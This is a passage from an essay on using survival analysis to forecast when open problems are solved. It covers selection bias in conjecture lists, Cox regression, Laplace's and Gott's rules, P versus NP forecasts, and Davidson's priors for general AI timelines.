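It could also matter that the AI Impacts list is more recent and may include some conjectures that Hisano and Sornette dropped because their dates were uncertain. AI Impacts put its data in a public spreadsheet, so anyone could test the first explanation by dividing the number of solutions by the total years at risk. Until somebody does, a forecaster would do better to calculate with each hazard separately than to average them.

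### How problems get onto a list

Both studies use conjectures notable enough to be mentioned on Wikipedia. Conjectures that are proved soon after they are posed rarely appear there. A 2019 column in Quanta Magazine suggests that if a conjecture is resolved within a few months, its creator should perhaps have thought about it longer before announcing it. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list severely underrepresents conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to resolve. Leaving out quick solutions makes the estimated hazard too low.

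Late entry causes a closely related error. Suppose a list admits a problem only after it has been open for 20 years. Of the eight invented problems, the two solved after 5 and 12 years would never appear, and neither would the one still open after 10. The other five have 255 years at risk and two solutions, which gives a hazard of 0.008 a year and a mean of almost 130 years, compared with 70 for the full set. The error comes from counting each problem's first 20 years as time at risk, when any problem solved in those years would not be on the list. Medical statisticians call late entry left truncation, and *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls the resulting error an immortality bias, because patients appear to have been at risk in a period when they could not have died.

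The remedy is to start counting each problem's years at risk when it enters the list. Subtracting 20 years from each of the five problems leaves 155 years at risk, and 2/155 is 0.013 a year, close to the original 0.014. In a Kaplan–Meier table, the historian leaves a problem out of the at-risk column until it reaches the age at which it entered the list. This is hard to do properly for famous conjectures, because they don't become famous on a definite date. The year an editor added a conjecture to Wikipedia is weak evidence of when it became well known enough to be added.

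Hisano and Sornette's cut-off suggests how large the effect is. It removed the open conjectures less than 20 years old, which were only 4 of the 84. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2% a year and mathematicians solve 1% of the open ones each year, about 38 of the 84 should have been that young. Leaving out young open problems would by itself make the estimated hazard slightly too high, because they add years at risk but no solutions. But the same filter also excludes young problems that mathematicians have already solved, and leaving those out affects the estimate more.

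A list of the problems open on a given date contains too large a share of long-lasting ones, even if the list is complete. Suppose mathematicians pose problems at a steady rate, and half last 10 years and half last 100. On any given day, ten in eleven open problems will be the 100-year kind. The problems on the list will therefore take 92 years to solve on average, compared with 55 for all problems. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* calls this length-biased sampling and treats it as a special case of left truncation. It affects any dataset that starts from a list of unsolved problems, such as Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900 or the Wikipedia page behind *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022). Counting only the years after the date of the list removes the error, but the resulting hazard applies to problems that have already been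 open for a while.

Other biases push the estimated hazard up. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. An unsolved question from 1750 that everybody forgot isn't on Wikipedia, so its long wait is missing from the data. Very recent solutions may also be over-represented because they are fresh in people's minds. Hard conjectures may be more notable than easy ones, which would push the hazard down. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so together they could bias the estimate up or down. My guess is that the missing quick solutions dominate in the first few decades, and that forgetting matters mostly for problems more than a century or two old.

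How much this selection matters depends on the problem being forecast. Other famous problems that had already lasted 50 years are a sensible reference class for P versus NP, so the selection does little harm there if the historian counts the years correctly. But a hazard rate estimated from the Wikipedia list is likely to be much too low for a conjecture published last month.

Better lists would record problems before anyone knows how they will turn out. The database of Paul Erdős's problems partly does this. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke counted 1,105 problems there at the end of October 2025, 685 of them marked open, and noted that the list was still growing because Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganised sources. Each problem was added long after he posed it, so a historian who follows the open ones should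 count from the date of entry. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that the problems also vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much work people have put into them, so a single hazard rate for all of them would mean little.

The 68 problems in that benchmark are a more useful test, because Thomas Bloom chose them in advance as the ones still open that seemed most difficult and interesting. At a hazard of 1% a year, fewer than one of them should be solved a year. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 by 29 October 2026, all since June. Since Bloom picked hard problems, selection can hardly explain this, and the historical hazard no longer applies to this group.

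Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, went further by selecting problems without regard to fame. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from new mathematics papers, mostly posted since February 2026, so each problem enters at about the time its authors state it. A language model first labelled which conjectures were open, and a filter for subject left 2,261. A second model then rejected 337 of these (15%), which shows that the label "open" can be unreliable even for new problems. From the papers containing the remaining 1,924 conjectures, the team drew 200 at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate.

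OpenAI's models produced a candidate counterexample for 70 of the 200 conjectures and a candidate proof for 55. Most of these passed a check by another copy of the model, but no experts verified them. Some probably miss the point, since the counterexamples included a graph with one vertex and a group with one element, which may refute only a careless wording. Even so, if experts accepted just one in five of the 125 candidates, 25 of the 200 conjectures would have been resolved within about nine months of entering the dataset, compared with fewer than one on the AI Impacts curve.

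This comparison mixes two causes, because ordinary conjectures are easier than famous ones, and the ordinary ones here were also attempted with AI systems that didn't exist when mathematicians worked on the Wikipedia list. Separating the effect of difficulty from the effect of AI would take a random sample of conjectures from, say, 1990, with a record of what happened to each.

### Allowing for differences between problems

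So far every problem in the reference class has had the same hazard. A forecaster who thinks that prizes speed up solutions, or that number theory is slower than combinatorics, could make a separate curve for each group, but with sixty solutions the groups would soon be tiny. The usual alternative is Cox regression. It gives all problems one baseline hazard, λ₀(t), which may change with age in any way, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the problem's features x:

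λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(βx)

Statisticians call the features covariates. If x is 1 for problems with a prize and 0 for the rest, then exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that, at every age, an unsolved problem with a prize is twice as likely to be solved in the next year as one without.

To estimate β, the forecaster takes each age at which somebody solved a problem and calculates how likely it was to be that problem, out of all those at risk. Suppose that four of the eight invented problems have a prize and that the hazard ratio is 2. At age 5, the chance that the solved problem is a particular one with a prize is 2/(4 × 2 + 4 × 1), or one in six, and for one without a prize it is one in twelve. The baseline hazard cancels out of these fractions, so the forecaster doesn't need to know it. The forecaster then chooses the β that makes the actual sequence of solutions most likely.

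Neither conjecture study used covariates, but *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021) did, for a research task in machine learning. Over eight years, Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers by writing the code independently, and succeeded with 162. The event in this analysis is a successful reproduction. Raff took start dates from his reference manager and end dates from the history of a software library, which together covered 90 of the 162 successes. Those 90 took 219 days on average, but half took less than 54.

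Raff had no record of how long he had worked on the papers he failed to reproduce. He assumed he had spent at least as long on each as the average success took, which was 218.8 days, and entered each as a case censored at that time. Using the median of 53.5 days instead gave qualitatively the same results.

Raff tended to reproduce papers much faster when he found them more readable. The hazard ratio was 4.46 for papers whose readability he rated excellent, 2.70 for good, 0.85 for OK and 0.27 for low, so on any given day he was about 16 times as likely to finish reproducing an excellent paper as a low one. Raff describes the ratio of 4.46 as a 4.46-fold cut in the time taken, but the ratio multiplies the hazard, and the average time falls by the same factor only if the baseline hazard is constant. The model put pairs of papers in the right order 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

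Cox regression assumes that each ratio stays the same at all ages. Raff tested this and found a violation for two features, the number of equations and the year of the attempt. With 34 coefficients in the model, we should expect one or two false alarms, so this isn't much of a worry.

The data are a bigger concern, as Raff says. One person made all the attempts, working on them on and off, and calendar days are a poor measure of effort when somebody changes jobs or works on several papers at once. Raff also had to leave out the 72 successes without dates while keeping all the failures, which makes papers in general look slower to reproduce than they were. He judged readability himself, and a paper that took two years to reproduce may have come to seem badly written.

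For research problems, the historian should record each covariate as it stood at the start date, or record its changes over time. For example, mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 141 years before the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving it in 2000. If the dataset marks it as a prize problem from 1859, the regression will treat those 141 years as years with a prize, and may wrongly estimate that prizes delay solutions. Using the final number of published partial results causes the same bias, because a problem collects more of them the longer it stays open.

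The number of covariates must also be small. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per covariate, so Hisano and Sornette's sixty solved conjectures would support about six covariates, and a dataset with only a handful of solved AI problems wouldn't support any.

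## Forecasting a problem that is still open

A survival curve starts on the day somebody poses a problem, but most forecasts concern problems that have already been open for decades. The forecaster has to leave out the part of the curve that the problem has outlived. If a problem has been open for t years, the chance that somebody solves it within the next x years is

P(solved within x more years) = 1 − S(t + x)/S(t)

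The fraction is the share of the problems open at age t that will still be open at age t + x.

For the eight invented problems, the Kaplan–Meier curve drops to 0.547 at age 30 and to 0.273 at age 60. A new problem therefore has a 73% chance of being solved within 60 years. A problem that is still open at age 30 has a 50% chance of being solved by age 60, because 1 − 0.273/0.547 is 0.5. Its chance is lower because the 73% includes the 45% of problems that mathematicians solve in the first 30 years.

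With a constant hazard h, the age cancels out and the chance is 1 − exp(−hx).

### P versus NP by 2024

Hisano and Sornette ended their 2012 paper with a forecast for P versus NP. They gave it a 41% chance of a solution by 2024 and called Arbesman and Courtland's figure of roughly 50% "rather optimistic". Counting from Cook's statement of 1971, the problem was 41 years old in 2012 and would be 53 in 2024. Their hazard of 0.01 a year gives a much lower chance for those 12 years:

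1 − exp(−0.01 × 12) = 0.11

The figure of 41% appears if the count starts in 1971:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41

This is the chance that mathematicians solve a problem in its first 53 years. Of 100 problems posed in 1971, they would solve about 34 by 2012 and another seven or eight by 2024. P versus NP was still open in 2012, so it was one of the remaining 66, and its chance of being solved by 2024 was seven or eight in 66, or about 11%.

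The mistake is more obvious with an older problem. Counting from 1859, the same formula gives a 78% chance that someone had solved the Riemann hypothesis by 2012, when it was known to be unsolved.

Hisano and Sornette may not have made this mistake. They don't show their working, so the match with 41% could be a coincidence. They also say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, which the calculation above ignores. If the hazard was 0.01 in 1971 and has grown by 2% a year since, the chance counted from 1971 rises to 61%, and the chance for a problem still open in 2012 is 27%. To get 41% for a problem still open in 2012, the hazard would have to average 0.044 a year over the next 12 years, as it would if it was 0.01 in about 1944 and grew by 2% a year from then on. Hisano and Sornette say their fitted distribution is for a community of mathematicians of constant size, but they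 don't say which year's size they mean. It seems more likely that they forgot to account for the problem's age, since this gives 41% without further assumptions.

Arbesman and Courtland may have made the same mistake. According to Hisano and Sornette, they built a cumulative distribution from the waiting times of 18 solved problems. If about half of those problems had taken 53 years or less, reading the distribution at 53 years would give their answer of 50%. But P versus NP had already been open for 39 years when they published. With a constant hazard and a median of 53 years, the chance of a solution in the remaining 14 years would have been 17%. Even that is probably too high, because the sample included only solved problems.

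Bergal reports an AI Impacts half-life of 117 years, which gives a 7% chance for 2012 to 2024. So the two estimates from larger datasets are about one in ten, once the forecaster accounts for the problem's age. In the journal version, Hisano and Sornette (2013) warn that critics can call any such estimate meaningless if it ignores the conjecture's subject and whether mathematicians think it worth pursuing.

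### What happened

Nobody solved P versus NP by 2024, and it was still open on 10 June 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). This blog post argues that there isn't even a viable approach and predicts that neither people nor machines will find a proof in the writer's lifetime. It argues this partly by pointing to a "huge chasm" between the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved and the Clay Millennium problems. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis five months later weakened that part of the argument, but the rest is specific to P versus NP. Proving that P and NP differ requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm, including strange ones that don't search for a solution, and nobody knows how to reason about all of them at once.

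One unsolved problem is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Arbesman and Courtland's figure gave a 50% chance that P versus NP would still be open after 2024, while the 117-year half-life gave 93%. A reader who had found the two equally credible should now favour the half-life by about 65 to 35. A forecaster would need more problems to learn more. Six of the seven Clay problems were open in 2012, and Metaculus' *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* still listed six in November 2025. If each problem had a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, and the solutions were independent, the chance that none would be solved was only 4%. If each had an 11% chance, it was 49%.

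Wording can also make a missed forecast look correct. Arbesman gave even odds of a solution by 2024, but New Scientist's 2011 feature *The million-dollar puzzle that could change the world* reported this as a prediction that a solution was "not likely to arrive before 2024". Anyone who read only the feature would think he had been right.

The computer scientist William Gasarch (2002) polled his colleagues, and 79 of them said when they expected a resolution. Five chose 2002 to 2009 and twelve chose 2010 to 2019, so 22% expected it before 2020. According to New Scientist, 45% expected it by 2050. A constant hazard of 0.01 per year from 2002 would give a 16% chance of a resolution before 2020 and a 38% chance by 2050. The experts were slightly more optimistic, though the share of people who pick a date before 2050 isn't a probability. For example, someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of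 a solution by 2050 would pick a later date.

In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus predicted that P versus NP would be solved in September 2072. If this date is a median, it is earlier than the median of about 2095 that a constant hazard of 0.01 per year would give. The same small group predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059, and Alpöge released his Lean proof a year after that forecast.

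### Rising, constant and falling hazards

Gasarch told New Scientist in 2011 that people had probably become more pessimistic about P versus NP since his poll, because ten years had brought little progress. Growing more pessimistic makes sense if the hazard falls as a problem ages, but not if it is constant. Gerhard Woeginger, who kept a list of claimed proofs, told the magazine that the simple ideas don't work and nobody knows where to look for new tools, which is one reason the hazard might fall.

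The hazard would rise over time if a solution depended on earlier steps. Computational Complexity suggests that anyone tempted by P versus NP should start with something simpler, such as proving that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem in time proportional to the square of its size. (The satisfiability problem is to determine whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.) Even that seems out of reach. Suppose a problem has two stages, each with a hazard of 2% a year, and the second can't start until the first is complete. The mean time to solution is 100 years, the same as with a constant hazard of 1%, but the hazard for the whole problem starts at zero and rises towards 2%.

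In this example, a forecaster who knows which stage the work has reached can do much better than one who knows only the problem's age. Based on age alone, a 41-year-old problem has an 11% chance of being solved in the next 12 years. The chance is 2.5% if nobody has completed the first stage and 21% if somebody has.

The hazard (the chance of a solution) could also rise sharply when a new tool arrives and decline as people exhaust its uses, as a reader suggested in a comment on Lipton's post about P versus NP. These changes would depend on when tools arrive rather than on the problem's age, so a curve based on age would average them out.

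Hisano and Sornette fitted four distributions to their conjectures and couldn't tell which was right. The distributions imply different hazards, and the differences matter more for old problems. The last two columns below use Hisano and Sornette's best-fitting parameters.

| Distribution | Hazard as a problem ages | P versus NP, 2012 to 2024 | A 150-year-old problem, next 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
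| Exponential | constant | 11% | 39% |
| Lognormal | rises for about 25 years, then falls | 12% | 28% |
| Inverse Gaussian | rises, then stays near 2% a year | 21% | 66% |
| Burr type III | falls almost from the start | 9% | 12% |

The exponential, lognormal and inverse Gaussian distributions all imply that mathematicians solve 41% or 42% of conjectures within 53 years, but they differ in when those solutions come. With the inverse Gaussian, few come early, so more of the 42% are still to come at age 41. This distribution describes how long a quantity takes to reach a fixed level if it fluctuates randomly but drifts upwards, which is a reasonable picture of a problem that people solve by accumulating partial results. For a 150-year-old problem, the chance of a solution within 50 years ranges from 12% to 66% depending on the distribution, and the data can't narrow that range.

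### A mixture of easy and hard problems

The earlier group of 50 easy and 50 hard problems had a falling hazard because most of the easy ones went first. More generally, suppose each problem has its own constant hazard h, and that h varies between problems according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape a and rate b. The average hazard of new problems is a/b. To get the survival function for the group, the forecaster averages exp(−ht) over all the problems, which gives

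S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a

The hazard of the group at age t is a/(b + t). It starts at a/b and halves by the time the problems are b years old. The shape a describes how alike the problems are. When a is large and b is correspondingly large, the problems all have nearly the same hazard and the curve is close to an exponential.

With a = 1 and b = 100, the average hazard of new problems is 1% a year, the same as Hisano and Sornette's. By age 41 it has fallen to 1/141, or 0.7%. The chance of a solution to P versus NP between 2012 and 2024 is then

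1 − (100/153)/(100/141) = 12/153 = 0.08

If the problems are more alike, with a = 5 and b = 500, the starting hazard is the same and the chance is 10%. How much the problems differ therefore hardly matters over 12 years, but it matters more in the long run. With a = 1, half of new problems last more than 100 years, and half of those that reach age 41 last at least another 141 years. The mean time to solution is infinite because a few extremely hard problems dominate the average, so a forecaster using this curve should quote medians.

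### Laplace's rule

The mixture needs values for a and b, which have to come from data on other problems. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, needs only the age of the problem itself. It treats each year as a trial with an unknown probability p of success, and takes every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally plausible before the first trial. The chance of t failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)^t over all values of p:

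∫₀¹ (1 − p)^t dp = 1/(t + 1)

This is a survival function, so the chance of a solution within x more years follows from the same formula as before:

1 − (t + 1)/(t + x + 1) = x/(t + x + 1)

For P versus NP in 2012, Laplace's rule gives 12/54, or 22%, about three times as much as the mixture with b = 100. Its survival function is the same as that of a mixture with a = 1 and b = 1, so the two forecasts differ only in their starting hazard, which is much too high in Laplace's rule. At t = 0, the rule gives a new problem a 50% chance of being solved within a year. Few mathematicians would give those odds to a problem like P versus NP, but the forecast still depends on them after 41 years of failure.

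Critics of Laplace's rule object that its answer depends on the unit of time, which is arbitrary. The choice of unit makes little difference for an old problem. In 2012, P versus NP was about 492 months old, so the rule gives a probability of 144/637, or 22.6%, that it would be solved in the next 144 months. Counting in years gives 22.2%, and counting in days gives almost the same result as counting in months.

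For a new problem, though, the objection is decisive. If each trial is a year, the chance of a solution in the first year is 50%. If each trial is a month, the chance is 12/13, or 92%, and if each is a day, it is more than 99%. The forecaster assumes even odds of a solution in the first trial each time, which is a much stronger assumption when the trial is a day than when it is a year.

One remedy is to add imaginary failures before the first trial. With 99 years of them, x/(t + x + 1) becomes x/(t + x + 100), which is the mixture with a = 1 and b = 100. The unit no longer matters much, because a forecaster who counts in months would replace the 100 years with 1,200 months. The AI researcher Tom Davidson's extension of Laplace's rule also lets the forecaster replace the initial 50% with a more plausible first-trial probability.

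Forecaster Nuño Sempere considers the same remedy in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice*. He applied the rule to open conjectures and planned to count how many had been solved after three, five and ten years. If a count fell outside the rule's 99% interval, he would become more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields. He might then find the number of imaginary trials that would have given the right answer after three years, and check whether the corrected rule did well after five and ten. This is a better test than fitting b to old data, because the later counts can still show that the chosen number was wrong.

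Laplace's rule can also treat each attempt, instead of each year, as a trial. Ken Regan (2020), in *Our Thoughts on P=NP*, counted 116 claimed solutions on Woeginger's list as of its last update in September 2016. Of these, 62 claimed that P equals NP and 49 that it doesn't. None has been accepted, so the rule gives the next claim a 1/118 chance, or 0.8%, of being accepted. A claim from an established researcher deserves a higher probability, but perhaps not much higher. In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of Hewlett-Packard announced a proof that Cook called a "relatively serious claim", but other researchers soon found fundamental flaws.

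### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that doesn't need a unit of time. Suppose a forecaster comes across a problem at a random moment between its start date and its solution. The share of the problem's total life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the problem has been open for t years, people will solve it within the next x years only if that share is at least t/(t + x). The chance of this is

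1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

For P versus NP in 2012, the result is 12/53, or 22.6%. Dividing Laplace's trials into ever shorter units leads to the same formula, and so does setting b to zero in the mixture with a = 1. The formula also follows from starting with the assumption that all hazard rates, however high, are equally plausible. The rule fails for a problem of age zero, because it implies that somebody will solve it immediately.

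The table compares the rules for P versus NP. The last column starts from 2026, when the problem was 55 years old. All the columns assume that researchers continue to solve problems at the historical rate.

| Rule | Solved 2012 to 2024 | Solved 2026 to 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life of 117 years | 7% | 6% |
| Mixture, a = 1 and b = 100 | 8% | 6% |
| Constant hazard of 0.01 | 11% | 10% |
| Laplace's rule | 22% | 15% |
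| Gott's rule | 23% | 15% |

Gott's rule gives a wide range. In their post on P versus NP, Lipton and Regan note that it implies a 90% chance that a problem will stay open for another one-nineteenth to nineteen times its present age. For P versus NP in 2012, that range ran from 2014 to 2791.

The weak point of Gott's argument is its assumption that the forecaster meets the problem at a random moment in its life. Regan learned about P versus NP in 1979, when the problem was eight years old. If that had been a random moment, he should have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of the problem within weeks or months of Cook's paper, and by the same reasoning the problem should have had about a one in a thousand chance of still being open in 2019. But Lipton heard of it so early because he worked in the field, as the post acknowledges. A forecaster who picks a problem because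 it is old and famous doesn't meet it at a random moment either.

### The conflict at 87 years

Lipton and Regan noticed that Gott's rule conflicts with a constant hazard. Gott's rule gives any open problem a 75% chance of staying open for at least another third of its present age, which is 29 years for a problem that is 87 years old. With a constant hazard of 0.01 a year, they calculate the chance of lasting those 29 years as 0.99 to the power of 29, or just under 75%. The gap widens for older problems. They add that the conflict isn't limited to a few extreme cases, because about 42% of conjectures reach age 87 at this hazard. They conclude that at least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and note that Hisano and Sornette's argument for a constant hazard is supported by data.

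Gott's rule and the constant hazard agree at 87 years only because Lipton and Regan used the 75% level. If they had asked when a problem has even odds of lasting as long again, the two methods would have agreed at 69 years, which is the half-life. The methods also disagree about younger problems, but in the opposite direction. For P versus NP in 2012, Gott's rule gives twice the chance of a solution that the constant hazard does.

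The post overstates the conflict by also treating 0.02, the growth rate of new conjectures, as a hazard. That would move the crossing up to 43 years and give a 100-year-old problem only a 36% chance of lasting another 50 years, compared with 67% by Gott's rule. With the actual hazard estimate of 0.01, the chance is 61%, so the two forecasts differ little at that age.

A mixture explains why the two methods disagree. A constant hazard of 0.01 is right for a forecaster who knows that every problem has exactly that hazard, because a problem's age then provides no further information. Gott's rule is right when the forecaster knows nothing about the hazard except what can be inferred from the problem's age. Real forecasters are somewhere in between, because they have a rough idea of the average hazard from other problems but don't know how hard this particular problem is.

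The table gives the chance that a problem will stay open for another third of its present age.

| Present age | Further years | Constant hazard of 0.01 | Gott's rule | Mixture, a = 1, b = 100 | Mixture, a = 2, b = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 | 90% | 75% | 93% | 86% |
| 87 | 29 | 75% | 75% | 87% | 75% |
| 300 | 100 | 37% | 75% | 80% | 64% |
| 900 | 300 | 5% | 75% | 77% | 59% |

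The mixture with a = 1 starts with the same hazard as the constant model and approaches Gott's rule as problems get very old. At ages in between, it predicts longer waits than either method. The mixture with a = 2 has a mean time to solution of 100 years, the same as the constant model. Its forecast agrees with both methods at age 87 and lies between them at the other ages in the table. It gives a 15% chance of P versus NP being solved between 2012 and 2024.

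A mixture therefore removes the contradiction, but the right numbers to use depend on how much problems differ in difficulty, and the evidence on this is thin. Hisano and Sornette found more very long waits than a constant hazard would produce, which favours a mixture, but the AI Impacts data fit a constant hazard closely over several centuries, though with a lower rate. For a 50-year-old problem and a horizon of a decade or so, choosing between a constant hazard and a mixture changes the answer by only a few percentage points. The choice matters far more for a problem that dates from antiquity, like whether odd perfect numbers exist. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) If the question is 2,000 years old, a constant hazard of 0.01 gives a 63% chance of an answer within the next century, and the mixture with a = 2 gives 9%.

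## Carrying the estimate over to an AI problem

Every hazard rate so far comes from mathematics. Applying the 117-year half-life of the AI Impacts conjectures to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge gives a 6% chance of a solution in the next ten years. That forecast is good only if AI problems stay open about as long as mathematical conjectures do, and they might not for several reasons.

### What the transfer assumes

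The estimate carries over only if the AI problem is about as hard as the conjectures. There is no common scale of difficulty for checking this, and the two kinds of problem can be hard in different ways. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which has meant the same thing since 1859, an AI problem concerns systems that change every year, so a method that gets honest answers from today's models may fail on their successors.

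The estimate also carries over only if the AI problem attracts about as much work as the past problems did. A conjecture may have only a handful of specialists working on it, and in some years nobody, while hundreds of people may work on a fault that delays a commercial product. If the hazard is proportional to the number of people working on a problem, ten times as many people would cut a half-life of 117 years to about 12.

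The two kinds of problem are also selected differently. Wikipedia's list contains conjectures that became famous over a long period, whether or not anyone solved them. A forecaster interested in AI usually starts from a problem that is open and worries people now, which leaves out the difficulties that researchers cleared up within a few months. This favours problems that take a long time to solve, but researchers also tend to put a problem on their agenda when they think they can make progress on it, which has the opposite effect.

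Finally, the start date has to mean the same thing in both fields. A conjecture usually dates from its first precise statement. An AI problem might date from a vague ambition, the first system that showed the problem, or the release of a benchmark, and these can be decades apart.

If each of these four differences could independently make the hazard wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a typical combined error would be a factor of four. A half-life of 117 years would then represent a range of about 30 to 470 years.

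### Davidson's rule

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the fullest attempt to forecast AI from how long problems in other fields took to solve. Written for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, it estimates the chance of general AI by the end of 2036. It defines general AI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

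Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much research is being done and whether general AI has arrived. Davidson asks what they should believe at the start of 2021. General AI is a far broader goal than eliciting latent knowledge, but the method needs only a start date and a first guess at the difficulty, so a forecaster can use it for narrower problems too.

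It extends Laplace's rule, which starts by giving the first year of effort a 50% chance of success. Davidson lets the forecaster choose four things:

- the start date, before which failures tell us very little about the chance of success afterwards
- what counts as a trial, which is a calendar year in everything that follows here
- the first-trial probability, the chance of success one would have given to the first year
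- the number of virtual successes, which controls how far each failure lowers the estimate

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(X + n). The chance that the next m years all fail is a product that begins

(X − 1 + n)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × …

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it. What remains is (X − 1 + n)/(X − 1 + n + m), and therefore

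P(success in m more trials after n failures) = m/(X − 1 + n + m)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and setting it to about 100 gives the mixture of easy and hard problems with a = 1 and b = 100. The first-trial probability is also easy to interpret, because the formula gives exactly a 50% chance of success within the first X − 1 years. Someone who chooses 1/300 is saying that general AI had a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

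The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster was about the problem's difficulty beforehand. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. With one virtual success, the estimate for the next year drops to 1/150. With 0.1 virtual successes, it drops to 1/600, which Davidson considers far too large a change, since 50 failures aren't surprising when the chance of success each year is 1 in 100. With 10, even a century of failure lowers the estimate only to 1/110, which he considers too small a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and his result varies little within that range.

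The start date matters less than one might expect if the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, the chance of general AI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, is 4.2% counting from 1956. It is 4.8% counting from 2000, when a large project could first afford a computer with roughly the power of a human brain, and 2.3% counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. One could even count from 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Treating every one of those years as a failed trial reduces the chance to 0.2%, but technological progress was much slower in ancient times. When Davidson weights the years by progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones, and the chance is 3.1%.

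### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The remaining input, the first-trial probability, has the largest effect on the answer and the least data to support it. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes and calls all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it supports | Davidson's view of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | most informative |
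| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and, if he has to pick one number, about 1/300.

Davidson lists 11 achievements for the ambitious technologies, with a median time of 75 years. His supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives a mean of 78 years. The examples include the paths from Lavoisier's textbook of 1789 to Mendeleev's periodic table of 1871, and from the first attempts at powered flight to the Moon landing. Taken at face value, a mean of 78 years suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

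All 11 are successes, so averaging them repeats the mistake of averaging only the conjectures that somebody has proved. Davidson knows this and divides his conservative estimate by three to allow for failed projects that aren't on the list, but he has no count of failures to justify the three. The calculation for censored cases shows how many failures dividing by three implies. Eleven successes averaging 78 years make about 860 years of effort. To cut the hazard to a third, failed projects must have added another 1,720 years, or two failures of average length for every success. If there were ten such failures for every success, he should have divided by 11.

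Davidson gives two reasons why the failures may matter less here. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is still working on the problem, and a field would probably give up on a hopeless goal. Second, most experts think general AI is feasible. Persistence is rather weak evidence, though, since alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. The report's reviewers proposed ambitions of this kind, including immortality and cheap gold, as another reference class. Davidson would give these goals a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start date and a higher initial probability of being impossible. This is partly because no serious field is now pursuing them, and because the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist.

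The end dates on the list also mark different kinds of event. The entry for steam power runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power. The entry for solar panels runs from 1881 to 2017, when they produced 2.6% of the world's electricity. In both cases a working device existed at the start, so the years measure how long it took to spread. Leaving out these two entries, along with electrification and the spread of the internet, lowers the average from 78 years to about 60. This raises the hazard, whereas including the missing failures would lower it.

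The class of transformative technologies is even smaller. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report names two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in 10,000 years is one in 5,000 per year, but Davidson assumes that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress. This raises the annual chance in 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40, depending on how one measures progress. General AI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its own chance should be lower, which makes these figures an upper limit rather than an estimate.

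The high-impact technologies of 2020 provide a check on whether the method predicts too much. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each gets generous odds, the method will predict a revolution every few years. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 of the ten to arrive in a decade, which is an annual chance of at most 1/200 each. This is consistent with a first-trial probability of 1/100 followed by 100 years of failure. He puts very little trust in the precise numbers.

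Davidson gives the mathematical conjectures the least weight, although they have the best data, because he doubts that building general AI is much like proving a theorem. His 1/170 is the constant annual hazard that corresponds to the AI Impacts half-life, but he uses it as a first-trial probability. With one virtual success, this puts the median at 169 years, while half of the conjectures in the data were resolved within 117. His method also lowers the annual probability after each year of failure, although the constant hazard that fitted those data doesn't change with age. For 2021 to 2036, his method gives a 6.4% probability of general AI, and the constant hazard gives 9%. A forecaster who wants to keep both the 117-year median and the updating can use a first-trial probability of 1/118, which gives 8%.

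### General AI by 2036

At the end of 2020, n was 64 and there were 16 years left until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule, with X at 2, gives

16/(1 + 64 + 16) = 0.20

and Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300 gives

16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 0.042

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the end of 2026, assuming general AI as Davidson defines it hasn't arrived by then.

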